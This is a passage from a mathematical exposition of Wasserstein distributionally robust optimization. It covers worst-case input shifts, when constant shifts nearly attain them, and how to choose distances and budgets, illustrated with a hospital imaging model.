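Which displacements turn all three inequalities into equalities? The first is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for vectors, where equality requires E Z to point along a. The second compares ‖E Z‖² with E‖Z‖². These differ by tr Cov(Z), the sum of the variances of the coordinates of Z, so equality requires Z to be constant. The third requires Z to use the whole budget. Only one displacement meets all three conditions:

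Z = εa/‖a‖.

For a = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the length of a is 5 and the best shift is (0.06, 0.08). It raises the loss at every input by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. Using the whole budget on the second coordinate, where the loss is steeper, raises the loss by only 0.4.

Any displacement that comes close to the maximum must also be close to this constant. Write Z* for εa/‖a‖ and expand the square:

E‖Z − Z*‖² = E‖Z‖² + ε² − 2(ε/‖a‖)·(a·E Z) ≤ 2ε² − 2(ε/‖a‖)·(a·E Z).

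If Z achieves 99% of the maximum rise, the right-hand side is 0.02ε², so the root-mean-square distance between Z and Z* is at most about 0.14ε.

Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, prove that this shift is a worst case for every order p ≥ 1 and every reference distribution with a finite p-th moment. They show that the means of the distributions in the Wasserstein ball fill exactly the ball of radius ε around the mean of P. Since the expected value of a linear loss depends only on the mean, the adversary only has to choose the best mean in that ball. Lanzetti, Bolognani and Dörfler (2022), in *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space*, prove that the worst case is unique for W₂ when P has a density, and the equality argument above extends this to any P. The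 worst case is not unique in the W₁ ball, because any displacement in the direction of a whose mean length is ε does equally well, including one that moves a few inputs a long way.

A loss can be linear in the uncertain quantity even if it is curved in the decision. Bomze and colleagues study the choice of non-negative weights w, adding up to one, that minimise wᵀMw when the matrix M is uncertain. For fixed w, this loss is linear in the entries of M, so the worst distribution adds the same matrix, εwwᵀ/‖w‖², to every possible M. This raises the expected loss by ε‖w‖², which is largest when all the weight is on one item. The worst shift depends on w, just as the worst shift for a model with a linear loss depends on a. If retraining changes a, the old shift raises the expected loss by only a fraction of the new maximum increase, equal to the cosine of the angle between the old and new a.

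### Other losses that reach the Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a·x is ‖a‖, so the Lipschitz bound E f(X) + Lε is exact for a linear loss. No loss with the same L can have a larger worst-case rise, but some nonlinear losses have the same one. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, identify all the convex losses whose worst-case rise is exactly Lε for every P and every ε. They are the maxima of linear functions, with constants added, whose slope vectors all have length L. Examples include the length ‖x‖ and the absolute value |a·x + b|.

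For these losses, the best direction can change from input to input. Let f(x) = ‖x‖ in the plane, let P be uniform on the circle of radius 1, and let ε = 0.1. An adversary who moves every input straight outwards raises the risk by 0.1. A constant shift of the same length moves some inputs outwards and others inwards, and raises the risk by only about 0.0025. The gradient has length 1 everywhere on the circle, but its average over the circle is zero. For a constant shift to work well, the gradients must agree in direction as well as length.

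### The best displacement for a smooth loss

For a β-smooth loss, we can find the best displacement from the dual formula. Let λ be the optimal multiplier and suppose Z is an optimal displacement. For the two sides of the dual formula to be equal, Z must maximise f(X + Z) − λ‖Z‖² separately at almost every input. The gradient of this expression in Z is zero at a maximum, so

∇f(X + Z) = 2λZ.

Each input therefore moves in proportion to the gradient at its destination. Lanzetti and colleagues derive similar conditions for a wider class of problems, in which the quantity to maximise may be a nonlinear function of the whole distribution.

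The best displacement approaches the uphill displacement, ε∇f(X)/G, as the budget shrinks. Bartl and colleagues call this approximation a "deterministic shift". It is deterministic because X alone determines its size and direction, but it still varies with X.

For budgets below G/(2β), a best displacement exists, is unique and depends only on X. If the multiplier λ exceeds β/2, then f(x + z) − λ‖z‖² is strictly concave in z, so each input x has one best move, whose length is at least ‖∇f(x)‖/(2λ + β). The root-mean-square length of these moves therefore reaches every value below G/(2β) as λ falls towards β/2, and it shrinks to zero as λ grows, so some λ uses exactly the budget. For larger budgets, two destinations may tie, and an adversary might need to randomise between them. Sauldubois shows that, if P has no atoms, excluding randomised displacements does not change the worst-case risk.

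In the softplus example, with X standard normal and ε = 0.2, the optimal multiplier is about 1.45. The best move z at input x solves s(x + z) = 2.9z, where s is the sigmoid function. An input at −2 moves right by 0.04, one at 0 by 0.19 and one at 2 by 0.31. The adversary moves inputs furthest where the classifier is already wrong, because the loss is steepest there.

### What a constant shift gains

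Now restrict the adversary to a constant vector v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. By Taylor's inequality, the rise in risk differs from v·E∇f(X) by at most βε²/2. The first-order part is largest when v points along the mean gradient, where it equals ε‖E∇f(X)‖. The unrestricted adversary's first-order gain is εG. A constant shift therefore achieves the fraction

r = ‖E∇f(X)‖/G

of the largest possible first-order gain. To see what it misses, split the mean square of the gradient into two parts:

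G² = ‖E∇f(X)‖² + tr Cov(∇f(X)).

The second term is the total variance of the gradient across inputs. If it is zero, r = 1. If it is 10% of G², r is still 0.95, and at 25%, r is 0.87. If it equals G², no constant shift has a first-order effect.

The uphill displacement ε∇f(X)/G has mean squared length ε². Of this, r²ε² is the squared length of the mean displacement, which shifts the distribution as a whole. The remaining (1 − r²)ε² comes from differences between the displacements of different inputs, which change the distribution's shape.

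For softplus, the mean gradient is E s(X) = 0.5 and G ≈ 0.542, so r ≈ 0.92. At ε = 0.2, moving every input right by 0.2 raises the mean loss by 0.1041, compared with 0.1122 for the best displacement. The constant shift thus achieves 93% of the worst-case increase, close to the first-order ratio r.

A constant shift can be exactly optimal for a curved loss, but only if the gradient is the same at almost every shifted input. This follows from putting Z = v into the equation for the best displacement, which gives ∇f(X + v) = 2λv. Conversely, if the gradient equals a fixed vector c at almost every shifted input, with v = εc/‖c‖ and ε ≤ ‖c‖/β, then the constant shift v is optimal. The loss may still curve outside the region where the shifted inputs lie.

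### Why smoothness is not enough

The worst shift can be far from constant even when the loss is smooth and the budget is small. A small budget keeps inputs close to where they started, and a smooth loss is nearly linear over such short distances. But the inputs may be far from one another, and the loss can have a different slope at each.

Nor does it help to know that β is small. Multiplying the loss by 0.001 multiplies β by 0.001 too, but leaves r unchanged, since r is a ratio of gradients. What we need is for the gradient to vary little, relative to its mean, over the region where P has its mass. A simple bound uses two independent inputs X and X′ from P:

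tr Cov(∇f(X)) = ½·E‖∇f(X) − ∇f(X′)‖² ≤ (β²/2)·E‖X − X′‖² = β²·tr Cov(X).

The gradient is therefore nearly constant if β times the spread of the inputs is small compared with ‖E∇f(X)‖. The bound holds for every P, but it assumes the largest curvature at every input and in every direction.

A Poincaré inequality uses average curvature instead. It says that a function with small slopes has a small variance: for some constant C that depends on P, and for every smooth function h with finite variance,

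Var h(X) ≤ C·E‖∇h(X)‖².

For a normal distribution, the smallest such C is the largest variance in any direction, so C = 1 for a standard normal in any number of dimensions. To apply the inequality, let h be each partial derivative of f in turn and add up the results. The left-hand sides add up to the total variance of the gradient, and the gradients of the partial derivatives are the rows of the matrix ∇²f, so

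tr Cov(∇f(X)) ≤ C·E‖∇²f(X)‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Combining this with the formula for G² gives a guarantee for the constant shift:

r ≥ 1/√(1 + C·E‖∇²f(X)‖_F²/‖E∇f(X)‖²).

For softplus, the mean squared curvature is E s′(X)² ≈ 0.0448, and the variance of the gradient is 0.0434. The guarantee is r ≥ 0.921, and the actual value is 0.923. The simple bound, with β² = 0.0625, gives r ≥ 0.894.

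The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose X is standard normal in 10,000 dimensions, and the loss is curved in only 10 of them, with curvature at most β. The simple bound on the variance of the gradient is 10,000β², while the Poincaré bound is at most 10β².

Some distributions satisfy no Poincaré inequality. Suppose P has two separate clusters of equal weight, and the loss has slope −1 on one and slope 1 on the other, and bends only in the gap between them. The curvature is zero throughout both clusters, but the gradient has mean zero and variance 1, so r = 0. An adversary would move the clusters in opposite directions. Images from two machines could form clusters like these. A finite sample also consists of separate points, so the inequality has to refer to the distribution that produced the sample. We can still calculate the gradient's variance directly on the sample.

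### Stretching and shifting a quadratic loss

Let f(x) = x²/2 and let X be normal with mean m and variance 1. The gradient at x is x itself, so G = √(1 + m²), β = 1 and E∇f(X) = m. The best displacement is

Z = εX/G.

The adversary's best move is to multiply every input by 1 + ε/G, which stretches the distribution about zero, where the loss has its minimum. As with any loss of this form, this raises the risk by the full smooth bound, εG + ε²/2. The best constant shift has length ε and points away from the minimum, and it raises the risk by ε|m| + ε²/2. If m = 0, either direction works equally well. The figures for ε = 0.1 are as follows.

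| Mean m | Rise from the best displacement | Rise from the best constant shift | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.105 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.321 | 0.305 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 1.010 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

At m = 0, the adversary increases the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 and leaves the mean unchanged. Bomze and colleagues quote a formula for the W₂ distance between normal distributions. In one dimension, the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Here that is 0² + 0.1², so the distance is 0.1, which is within the budget.

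At m = 10, the best displacement is still a stretch about zero, but it is close to a translation. An input at 8 moves by 0.080, one at 10 by 0.100 and one at 12 by 0.119. The mean rises by 0.0995 and the standard deviation by 0.00995, so 99% of the squared budget goes into moving the mean. The rows of the table all have β = 1 but differ in how far the inputs are from the minimum, relative to their spread.

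A new scanner with less contrast also moves images by unequal amounts. If it halves the contrast about mid-grey, each pixel moves halfway towards mid-grey, which shrinks the distribution of images. A scanner that adds the same pattern of brightness to every image instead shifts the distribution by a constant.

Stretching also appears in portfolio problems. Lanzetti and colleagues look for the distribution that maximises E[w·X] + ρ·Var(w·X), where w·X is the loss on a portfolio w and ρ > 0 sets the weight on its variance. When P has a density, the unique worst case shifts every input by the same amount along w and stretches the distribution along w about its mean. To first order, the shift and the stretch each use half the squared budget when ρ times the standard deviation of w·X is ½. As ρ goes to zero, only the constant shift remains. The bounds derived above don't cover this objective,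 because variance is not the expectation of a fixed function, but the split between shift and stretch still depends on the gradient's mean and variation in the same way.

### Labels and errors of opposite sign

In classification, a constant shift may not be the adversary's best move even when the model is linear. Let the label Y be 1 or −1, and let the loss be Y·(b·X), so the model does badly when the score b·X has the same sign as Y. Huang and colleagues show that, with the labels fixed, the worst-case rise is exactly ε‖b‖. An adversary achieves this by moving inputs with label 1 by εb/‖b‖ and inputs with label −1 by the same distance in the opposite direction. The mean gradient is E[Y]·b, so r = |E Y|. With equal numbers of each label, r = 0, and a constant shift raises the loss on one class by exactly as much as it lowers the loss on the other.

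In the softplus example, x was the amount by which the score favours the wrong class. Increasing x means raising the score for images with one label and lowering it for images with the other. For a linear classifier, the 92% figure therefore applies to a test with one shift for each label, not a single shift of all the images.

With labels, some of the losses that reached the Lipschitz bound earlier no longer do. The adversary tries to raise the score for one label and lower it for the other. A score of ‖x‖ can rise at the full rate from any point but cannot fall below zero. Huang and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean distance, linear functions plus a constant are the only non-constant functions that can both rise and fall by the full Lε within a distance ε of every point.

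Regression has a similar problem. For a linear model with prediction b·x and loss (b·x − y)²/2, the input gradient is the prediction error times b, so r is the absolute mean error divided by the root-mean-square error. Least squares with an intercept makes the errors average zero on the training data, so r = 0 there. The uphill displacement makes every error larger by the same percentage, whereas a constant shift makes the positive errors larger and the negative ones smaller, or the reverse. If the hospital's model overestimates bone age on some images and underestimates it on others, a constant shift may raise its average loss very little.

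Allowing a separate shift for each group of inputs often recovers much of the lost gain. If group k contains a fraction pₖ of the inputs and has mean gradient gₖ, the best such test moves each group in proportion to its gₖ. Its first-order gain is ε(Σ pₖ‖gₖ‖²)^½, which is a fraction (Σ pₖ‖gₖ‖²)^½/G of the full gain εG.

Research on adversarial examples studies constant shifts because one vector can make a network misclassify many images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, construct such vectors from relatively few images. They look for a direction in which a small change to the input greatly changes the values in one hidden layer, and they limit the change per pixel rather than its Euclidean length. Large changes of either sign score highly on this criterion. The analogous choice for a loss is the unit vector u that maximises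 E(u·∇f(X))², which can differ from the direction of the mean gradient. For the quadratic loss with m = 0, moving along the axis has a large effect on most inputs, but the effects cancel in the mean. If u has a large effect but r is small, a two-way test is worth trying, in which each input moves by εu or −εu, whichever raises its loss. To first order, this gains ε·E|u·∇f(X)|.

### Checking a constant-shift stress test

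The ratio r is cheap to estimate, because it requires only the gradient of the loss at each test input.

1. For each of N test inputs, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the input, holding the label and the model's parameters fixed.
2. Compute the mean gradient ḡ and the root-mean-square length Ĝ of the gᵢ. The plain ratio ‖ḡ‖/Ĝ tends to be too high, because random differences between gradients do not cancel completely in a finite sample. With 100 inputs and a true mean gradient of zero, it is typically about 0.1. A better estimate of r² is (N‖ḡ‖²/Ĝ² − 1)/(N − 1), which replaces ‖ḡ‖² with the average of gᵢ·gⱼ over pairs of different inputs. Treat a negative result as zero.
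3. Read r as the fraction of the worst-case rise that a constant shift can find at a small budget. At a given ε, the actual fraction is at least (‖E∇f(X)‖ − βε/2)/(G + βε/2), so the reading is reliable when βε is small compared with ‖E∇f(X)‖.
4. If r is close to 1, run the model on the inputs xᵢ + εḡ/‖ḡ‖. If not, use one shift per label, or move each input along its own gradient to xᵢ + εgᵢ/Ĝ.

Each of these tests uses exactly the budget on the sample, so its average loss is a lower bound on the sample's worst-case risk, provided the moved inputs are possible. It makes sense to run several and keep the highest result. When the budget is too large for the gradient at the starting point to be a good guide, one can search for the whole displacement instead. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, represent the worst case as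 a transport map, a function that assigns each input a destination, and test their method on synthetic and image data. The map can also move inputs outside the original sample.

The hospital's current model, with G = 0.5, has a worst-case risk of at least 0.295 at a budget of 0.2. If the mean gradient on its test images has length 0.1, then r = 0.2, and no constant shift within that budget can raise the average loss above 0.225.

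## Choosing the distance and the size of the budget

The bounds above take the budget and the distance between inputs as given, but a certificate means little until someone has chosen both. The choice of distance comes first because a budget of 0.2 can describe a drastic change to an image or one too small to see, depending on the units.

### The space and the norm

Every Wasserstein distance uses a ground cost c(x, x′) for moving one unit of probability from x to x′. Kuhn and colleagues allow any cost that is never negative, is zero when x′ = x and meets a mild continuity condition. The cost may be infinite, which forbids the move. So far the ground cost has been squared Euclidean distance.

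Moving each of d coordinates by s gives a Euclidean distance of s√d, so the same change per coordinate needs a larger budget in higher dimensions. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and changing each by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, needs a budget of 0.1 × 55.4 ≈ 5.5. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over the same image changes each coordinate by only 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The adversary can also concentrate the budget on a few coordinates. Since √30 ≈ 5.5, a budget of 5.5 is enough to change 30 coordinates, or ten whole pixels, from black to white.

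Dividing every distance by √d makes budgets comparable between images of different sizes. The budget is then a root-mean-square change per pixel, and the hospital's budget of 0.2 is measured this way from here on. If the pixels start at a root-mean-square distance of 0.25 from mid-grey, a scanner that halves the contrast causes a shift of 0.125.

The bounds do not depend on the unit of distance, as long as we use the same unit throughout. Dividing all distances by k divides ε by k, multiplies G by k and multiplies β by k², so εG and βε² stay the same. Combining a per-pixel budget with a gradient in raw Euclidean units makes εG too small by a factor of 55 for these small images.

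Rescaling some coordinates but not others changes the ball. Suppose a patient record contains age in years and a blood reading whose standard deviation is half a unit. In raw units, a one-year change in age counts as the same distance as a change of two standard deviations in the reading. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this dependence on the choice of units. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets a budget that allows the places where a programme will run to be poorer, more rural or larger than those in the planning data by up to a given number of standard deviations.

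For a general norm, we measure the gradient in the dual norm, ‖g‖\_\* = max of g·z over z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. This is the fastest rise in the loss per unit of the chosen distance. If the norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the gradient's dual norm is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. If we standardise the coordinates, we multiply each partial derivative by the standard deviation of its coordinate.

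Pixel-by-pixel distance is often a poor measure of how much an image has changed. Shifting an X-ray one pixel to the left can produce a larger distance than visibly reducing its contrast. We can instead measure distance in a learned representation, such as the list of numbers h(x) that a network computes in one of its last layers. If the loss depends on the image only through h(x), we can write f(x) = g(h(x)) and apply every bound to g, with the distribution of h(X) as the reference distribution. The constants G and β then describe only the last part of the network, which makes them easier to compute.

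However, such a certificate covers only shifts that are small in the representation. A faint pattern from a new scanner might hardly change the pixels but still move h(x) a long way. If h stretches distances by at most a factor K, the certificate covers every pixel shift up to ε/K, but K can be very large for a deep network. The representation must also come from the model being tested, since two images could have the same representation in another network and very different losses under this one. Budgets don't carry over between models either, because doubling every output of h and halving the weights applied to those outputs doubles all the distances without changing the model's predictions.

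### The order and rare failures

The order p determines how far an adversary can move a few inputs by concentrating the budget on them. If only a fraction q of the inputs move, each can travel ε/q^(1/p). For 1% of the inputs, this distance is 100ε when p = 1, 10ε when p = 2 and ε when p = ∞.

This matters most for rare failures. Suppose the model fails on a certain closed set of inputs, and every input from P is at distance D from that set. To make failures happen with probability q, the adversary must move a fraction q of the mass by at least D. The mean p-th power of the distance is then at least qDᵖ, and the budget limits it to εᵖ. So the highest possible failure probability is

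q = (ε/D)ᵖ for ε ≤ D,

and moving exactly this fraction to the nearest failure attains it. With ε = 0.1 and D = 1, the probability is 10% for p = 1 and 1% for p = 2. For p = ∞ it is zero, because no input can move farther than 0.1. It stays zero until ε reaches D, and then jumps to 100%.

Usually some inputs lie closer to failure than others. Let X be standard normal, and let the model fail above 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs. The worst-case shift moves the inputs already nearest to 6 up to 6. With ε = 0.1, the W₂ budget is enough to move everything above about 3, so the failure probability rises to 0.13%. In the W₁ ball it rises to 2.7%, and in the W∞ ball to only about two in a billion. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that, for reference distributions with power-law tails, the worst-case probability of exceeding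 a high level x falls off like x⁻ˢ, where s is the exponent in the ground cost. A W₂ certificate is therefore weak for very rare failures. To guarantee fewer than one in a million at D = 1, the budget would have to be below 0.001.

The order also affects the first-order term of the bound. Bartl and colleagues show that, for p between 1 and ∞, the worst-case risk initially rises at the rate

(E‖∇f(X)‖\_\*^q)^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1).

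For p = 2 and Euclidean distance, the rate is G. The rate approaches the mean length of the gradient as p grows and q approaches 1, and the largest gradient length under P as p falls to 1. In the softplus example, the rate is 0.5 for p = ∞, 0.542 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1.

The choice of order p depends on how the shift arises. A new scanner setting changes every image by a limited amount, which suits p = ∞. Occasional file corruption completely replaces a few inputs, which suits p = 1. The case p = 2 allows some of both, and it fits β-smooth losses because they differ from their linear approximation by at most a quadratic term. A loss that grows faster than the p-th power of the distance can make the worst-case risk infinite. Convenience also affects the choice. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses p = 1 because it permits an exact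 reformulation. That is a good reason when computing a portfolio, but it does not show which shifts are likely.

### The price of changing a label

When x includes a label y, the ground cost needs a price for changing it. A common form for p = 1 is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if y ≠ y′, and ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′.

So far κ has been infinite, which restricts the ball to shifts in the inputs. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also uses an infinite κ. At the other extreme, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) computes worst cases for handwritten threes and eights with κ = 0, so the adversary can relabel a three as an eight without changing the image or using any of the budget.

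With a finite κ, changing one label uses as much of the budget as moving one input a distance κ. A W₁ budget of ε therefore allows at most a fraction ε/κ of the labels to change. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) sets κ = 1, so a budget of 0.1 allows at most one label in ten to change. If we instead use W₂ and add κ² to the squared distance, the limit is (ε/κ)², or one label in a hundred. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) also uses a finite κ to model changes in both features and labels.

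For logistic regression, the distance κ assigned to a label change can be compared directly with an input's distance from the decision boundary. Let w be the classifier's weights and let m be the margin, the amount by which the score favours the right class. Changing the label raises the loss from log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to log(1 + eᵐ), an increase of exactly m. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) sets out a dual problem in which the multiplier λ is at least ‖w‖ and a label change incurs a penalty of κλ. The increase can therefore exceed the penalty only if m/‖w‖ > κ, which means that the input is on the correct side of the boundary and more than κ away from it. If there are no such inputs, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ε‖w‖, the same as when κ is infinite.

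If the distance between different labels is infinite, the certificate doesn't cover label changes, such as those that occur when annotators make mistakes or a hospital adopts a new standard for reading bone age. It also doesn't cover changes in how common each label is, which are easier to overlook. No mass can move between labels, so every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of each label as P. Suppose 25% of the test cases have a certain disease and 40% of the cases at a new clinic do. The distance to the new distribution is then infinite, even if the images of sick and healthy patients look exactly as before.

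We can handle a change in label proportions separately by bounding the mean loss for each label and weighting the bounds by the new proportions. If the mean loss is 0.50 on sick patients and 0.10 on healthy ones, the overall risk rises from 0.20 to 0.26 when the proportion of sick patients rises from 25% to 40%, even if the images within each group stay the same. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* combines a finite transport cost with limits on the label proportions. One version treats the proportions as known, and another estimates a 95% confidence interval for them from the labelled sample.

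Numerical labels such as bone age need a finite distance between them, because an infinite distance would rule out even a slightly different mix of ages. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which concerns clinical trials that reuse data from historical patients, adds the distance between outcomes to the distance between patients' characteristics. Changing an outcome by one unit then adds one unit of distance, so the mean outcome cannot differ by more than the W₁ budget.

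### Setting the budget from past shifts

Much of the literature centres the ball on a sample and chooses ε to cover sampling error, so the radius shrinks as the sample grows. A distribution shift, such as the change from an old scanner to a new one, needs a separate budget because collecting more images from the old scanner does not reduce the distance between the two distributions.

The natural basis for choosing the budget is how far similar distributions have differed before. A hospital could measure the distances between successive years, between sites or between groups of patients, and use one of the larger values. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) turns this into a rule with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the rule sorts T past distances in increasing order and, for 95% coverage, takes the one in position 0.95(T + 1), rounded up. With 19 past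 shifts, this is the largest distance. With fewer than 19, the position is past the end of the list, so the radius is infinite. The full method first predicts each distance from features such as volatility, then applies the same rule to the prediction errors.

The guarantee requires the past and new shifts to be exchangeable, meaning that the new one is as likely as any old one to hold a given place in the ranking. The guarantee also holds only on average. Over 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems, the calibrated W₁ ball contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, but the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

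Past data can be a very poor guide when conditions change. Guo simulated a sequence of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change. A rule that assumed exchangeability covered 59.3% of the points, while one that adapted the radius over time covered 94.9%. Both figures come from a single sequence and use an approximate distance, so the gap may differ in size in other settings. Even so, a hospital that has only ever changed software settings has little basis for setting a shift budget for its first new scanner.

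Measuring past distances is also hard in high dimensions. Two samples from the same distribution almost never coincide, so the distance between them is positive even though the true distance is zero. For standard normal inputs in 3,072 dimensions, two independent points are typically about 78 apart, and the W₂ distance between two samples of 1,000 points will almost certainly exceed 70. Real images vary in fewer directions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

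The Gelbrich bound, which Kuhn and colleagues recommend when the exact distance is out of reach, requires only means and covariances. If P has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and Q has μ′ and Σ′, then

W₂(P, Q)² ≥ ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½).

The bound is exact for normal distributions, constant shifts and a uniform loss of contrast. Otherwise it can be far too low, since distributions with equal means and covariances can still differ. So it can show that a proposed budget is too small, but not that one is large enough.

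### Setting the budget from a pilot sample

A hospital can also collect some images from the new scanner before relying on the model, and use them to measure the coming shift without assuming that it resembles past ones. If these pilot images have labels, the hospital can estimate the new risk directly from the model's average loss on them, without a Wasserstein ball. The certificate is more useful when labels are expensive or arrive late, or when the pilot sample is too small or unrepresentative to estimate the risk reliably.

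When the new images have no labels, the distance between the old and new image distributions can understate the shift. Suppose the images are distributed as before, but each kind of image now goes with a different bone age. The distance between the image distributions is then zero, even though the distance between the distributions of image–label pairs is positive.

Pairing avoids both this problem and the high-dimensional one. If the same patients have images from both scanners, matching each patient's two images is a valid transport plan that keeps every label fixed. Its root-mean-square distance is at least the W₂ distance. We only have to estimate an average over patients, not search for the best plan among thousands of images. Movement between the two scans makes the estimate too high, which is the safe direction. The practical difficulty is that a second X-ray exposes the patient to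 more radiation.

Suppose the paired difference is 0.08 per pixel. For the hospital's present model, with mean loss 0.20, G = 0.5 and β = ¼, the smooth bound is 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.241. If the mix of patients may also change, by up to 0.05, we can add the two budgets by the triangle inequality. The total budget is then 0.13, and the bound is about 0.267. A one-month pilot will not show how the scanner ages, so the budget needs a separate allowance for later drift.

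### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) calls choosing a plausible shift size one of the biggest challenges in using worst-case measures. It suggests asking instead how large a shift must be to push performance past a tolerated level. It measures shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the question makes just as much sense for W₂.

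Let Δ be the acceptable rise in risk. Setting εG + βε²/2 equal to Δ and solving for ε gives a tolerance that the smooth bound guarantees:

ε = (√(G² + 2βΔ) − G)/β.

Suppose the hospital will accept a mean loss of up to 0.30. For the present model Δ = 0.10, so the tolerance is (√0.30 − 0.5)/0.25 ≈ 0.191. If the uphill displacement leads to possible images, its lower bound shows that a shift of 0.211 can break the limit, so the true tolerance lies between 0.191 and 0.211. If the only change were a loss of contrast, a tolerance of 0.191 would cover a reduction of up to 76%, given the earlier figure of 0.25 for the distance from mid-grey. The paired difference of 0.08 is well within the tolerance.

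The alternative model, with mean loss 0.22 and G = 0.3, is the safer choice at this limit because its guaranteed tolerance of 0.242 exceeds the upper bound on the present model's tolerance. At a stricter limit of 0.24, the present model is safer. It tolerates at least 0.078, while the alternative tolerates at most 0.069 because its mean loss is closer to the limit. The ranking therefore depends on how much loss the hospital considers acceptable.

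*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive than fixing the size of the ball beforehand. They make models easier to compare, but a tolerance of 0.191 does not show whether the new scanner's shift will exceed it, so the hospital still has to compare that tolerance with past shifts or a pilot. A loose bound also makes a good model look fragile. The backward calculation may be most useful for deciding how much measurement is necessary. If every shift on record is below 0.05, for example, a rough estimate is enough.

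Gotoh and colleagues raise a related objection to setting the radius by a conventional confidence level when the aim is to train a model. They argue that there is no reason for a 95% level to lead to good performance on new data. They suggest computing solutions for a range of radii, plotting expected cost against sensitivity, and choosing a point where a small increase in expected cost gives a large reduction in sensitivity. This helps to choose between models, but does not show that the new distribution lies in the ball.

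### Balls that reweight the data

A ball can also be defined by comparing probabilities directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is the mean of log(dQ/dP) under Q, where dQ/dP is the ratio of the two probabilities at each input. The Pearson χ² divergence is the mean of (dQ/dP − 1)² under P. Both are infinite if Q gives any probability to inputs that are impossible under P, so every distribution in such a ball is a reweighting of P. If P is the empirical distribution of a sample, the ball contains only reweightings of the observed points.

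The two distances behave very differently, as two small examples show. If P puts all its mass at 0 and Q puts all its mass at 0.001, the W₂ distance is 0.001 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. If instead P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1,000, and Q changes the proportions to 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0002, but the W₂ distance is 100 because 1% of the mass has to move 1,000 units. A divergence ball therefore suits a change in the mix of patients when the images of each kind of patient stay the same. A new scanner produces previously unseen images, and only a ball that admits unseen inputs can contain their distribution.

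For reweighting, a divergence gives a convenient bound. If the χ² divergence is at most r, the mean loss can rise by at most √(r·Var f(X)), which follows from a formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. The bound doesn't involve a gradient or β, so it also applies to error rates. For an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.3, so with r = 0.04 the rate can rise to at most 16%. But a kind of failure that never occurs under P has probability zero throughout the divergence ball, whatever the radius, whereas the W₂ ball in the calculation above allowed it a probability of 1%.

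A limit on the Hellinger distance can still allow some unseen inputs. The squared distance is one minus the sum (or integral) of √(pq), where p and q are the probabilities under P and Q. It never exceeds 1, even for distributions with no inputs in common. If Q puts a fraction η of its mass on unseen inputs and keeps the rest in proportion to P, the squared distance is 1 − √(1 − η), so a limit of 0.005 on the squared distance allows about 1% of unseen inputs. Many papers on divergence balls exclude unseen inputs by definition. Bartl and colleagues need that convention when they group Hellinger balls with Kullback–Leibler balls as sets that contain no unseen inputs.

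A Hellinger ball limits how much mass is unseen but not how far away that mass lies. The same is true of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is a transport distance with a ground cost of 1 for every move, whatever its length. An adversary with a total variation budget can therefore send that fraction of the inputs to wherever the loss is highest, and if the loss has no upper bound, the worst-case risk is infinite.

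Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, address this problem for contamination, where an arbitrary distribution replaces a fraction ε of the data. They use data to find a bounded region that holds most of the probability, allow contamination only within it, and bound the risk outside it separately. Inside the region, the worst-case risk is (1 − ε) times the mean loss plus ε times the highest loss. With a mean loss of 0.20, a highest loss of 5 and 1% contamination, this gives 0.248. However, with 1,000 points set aside to select the region and 95% confidence, the method can't guarantee that the region holds more than about 95.7% of the probability.

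| Ball | Unseen inputs | Does the distance moved matter? | What governs the rise in risk for a small ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, Pearson χ² | excluded | no | standard deviation of the loss |
| Hellinger | limited fraction, anywhere | no | standard deviation of the loss, if the loss is bounded |
| Total variation | limited fraction, anywhere | no | range of the loss |
| W₂ | admitted | yes | root-mean-square gradient, G |

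A real shift may involve both new images and a new mix of patients. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) attaches a weight to each data point and lets the adversary change both the weights and the points. Two parameters set how much each kind of change counts against the budget. If reweighting counts infinitely much, the adversary can change only the points. This approach is more flexible than either ball alone, but the user has to judge how many units of movement should count the same as one unit of reweighting.

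### Separate budgets for separate regions

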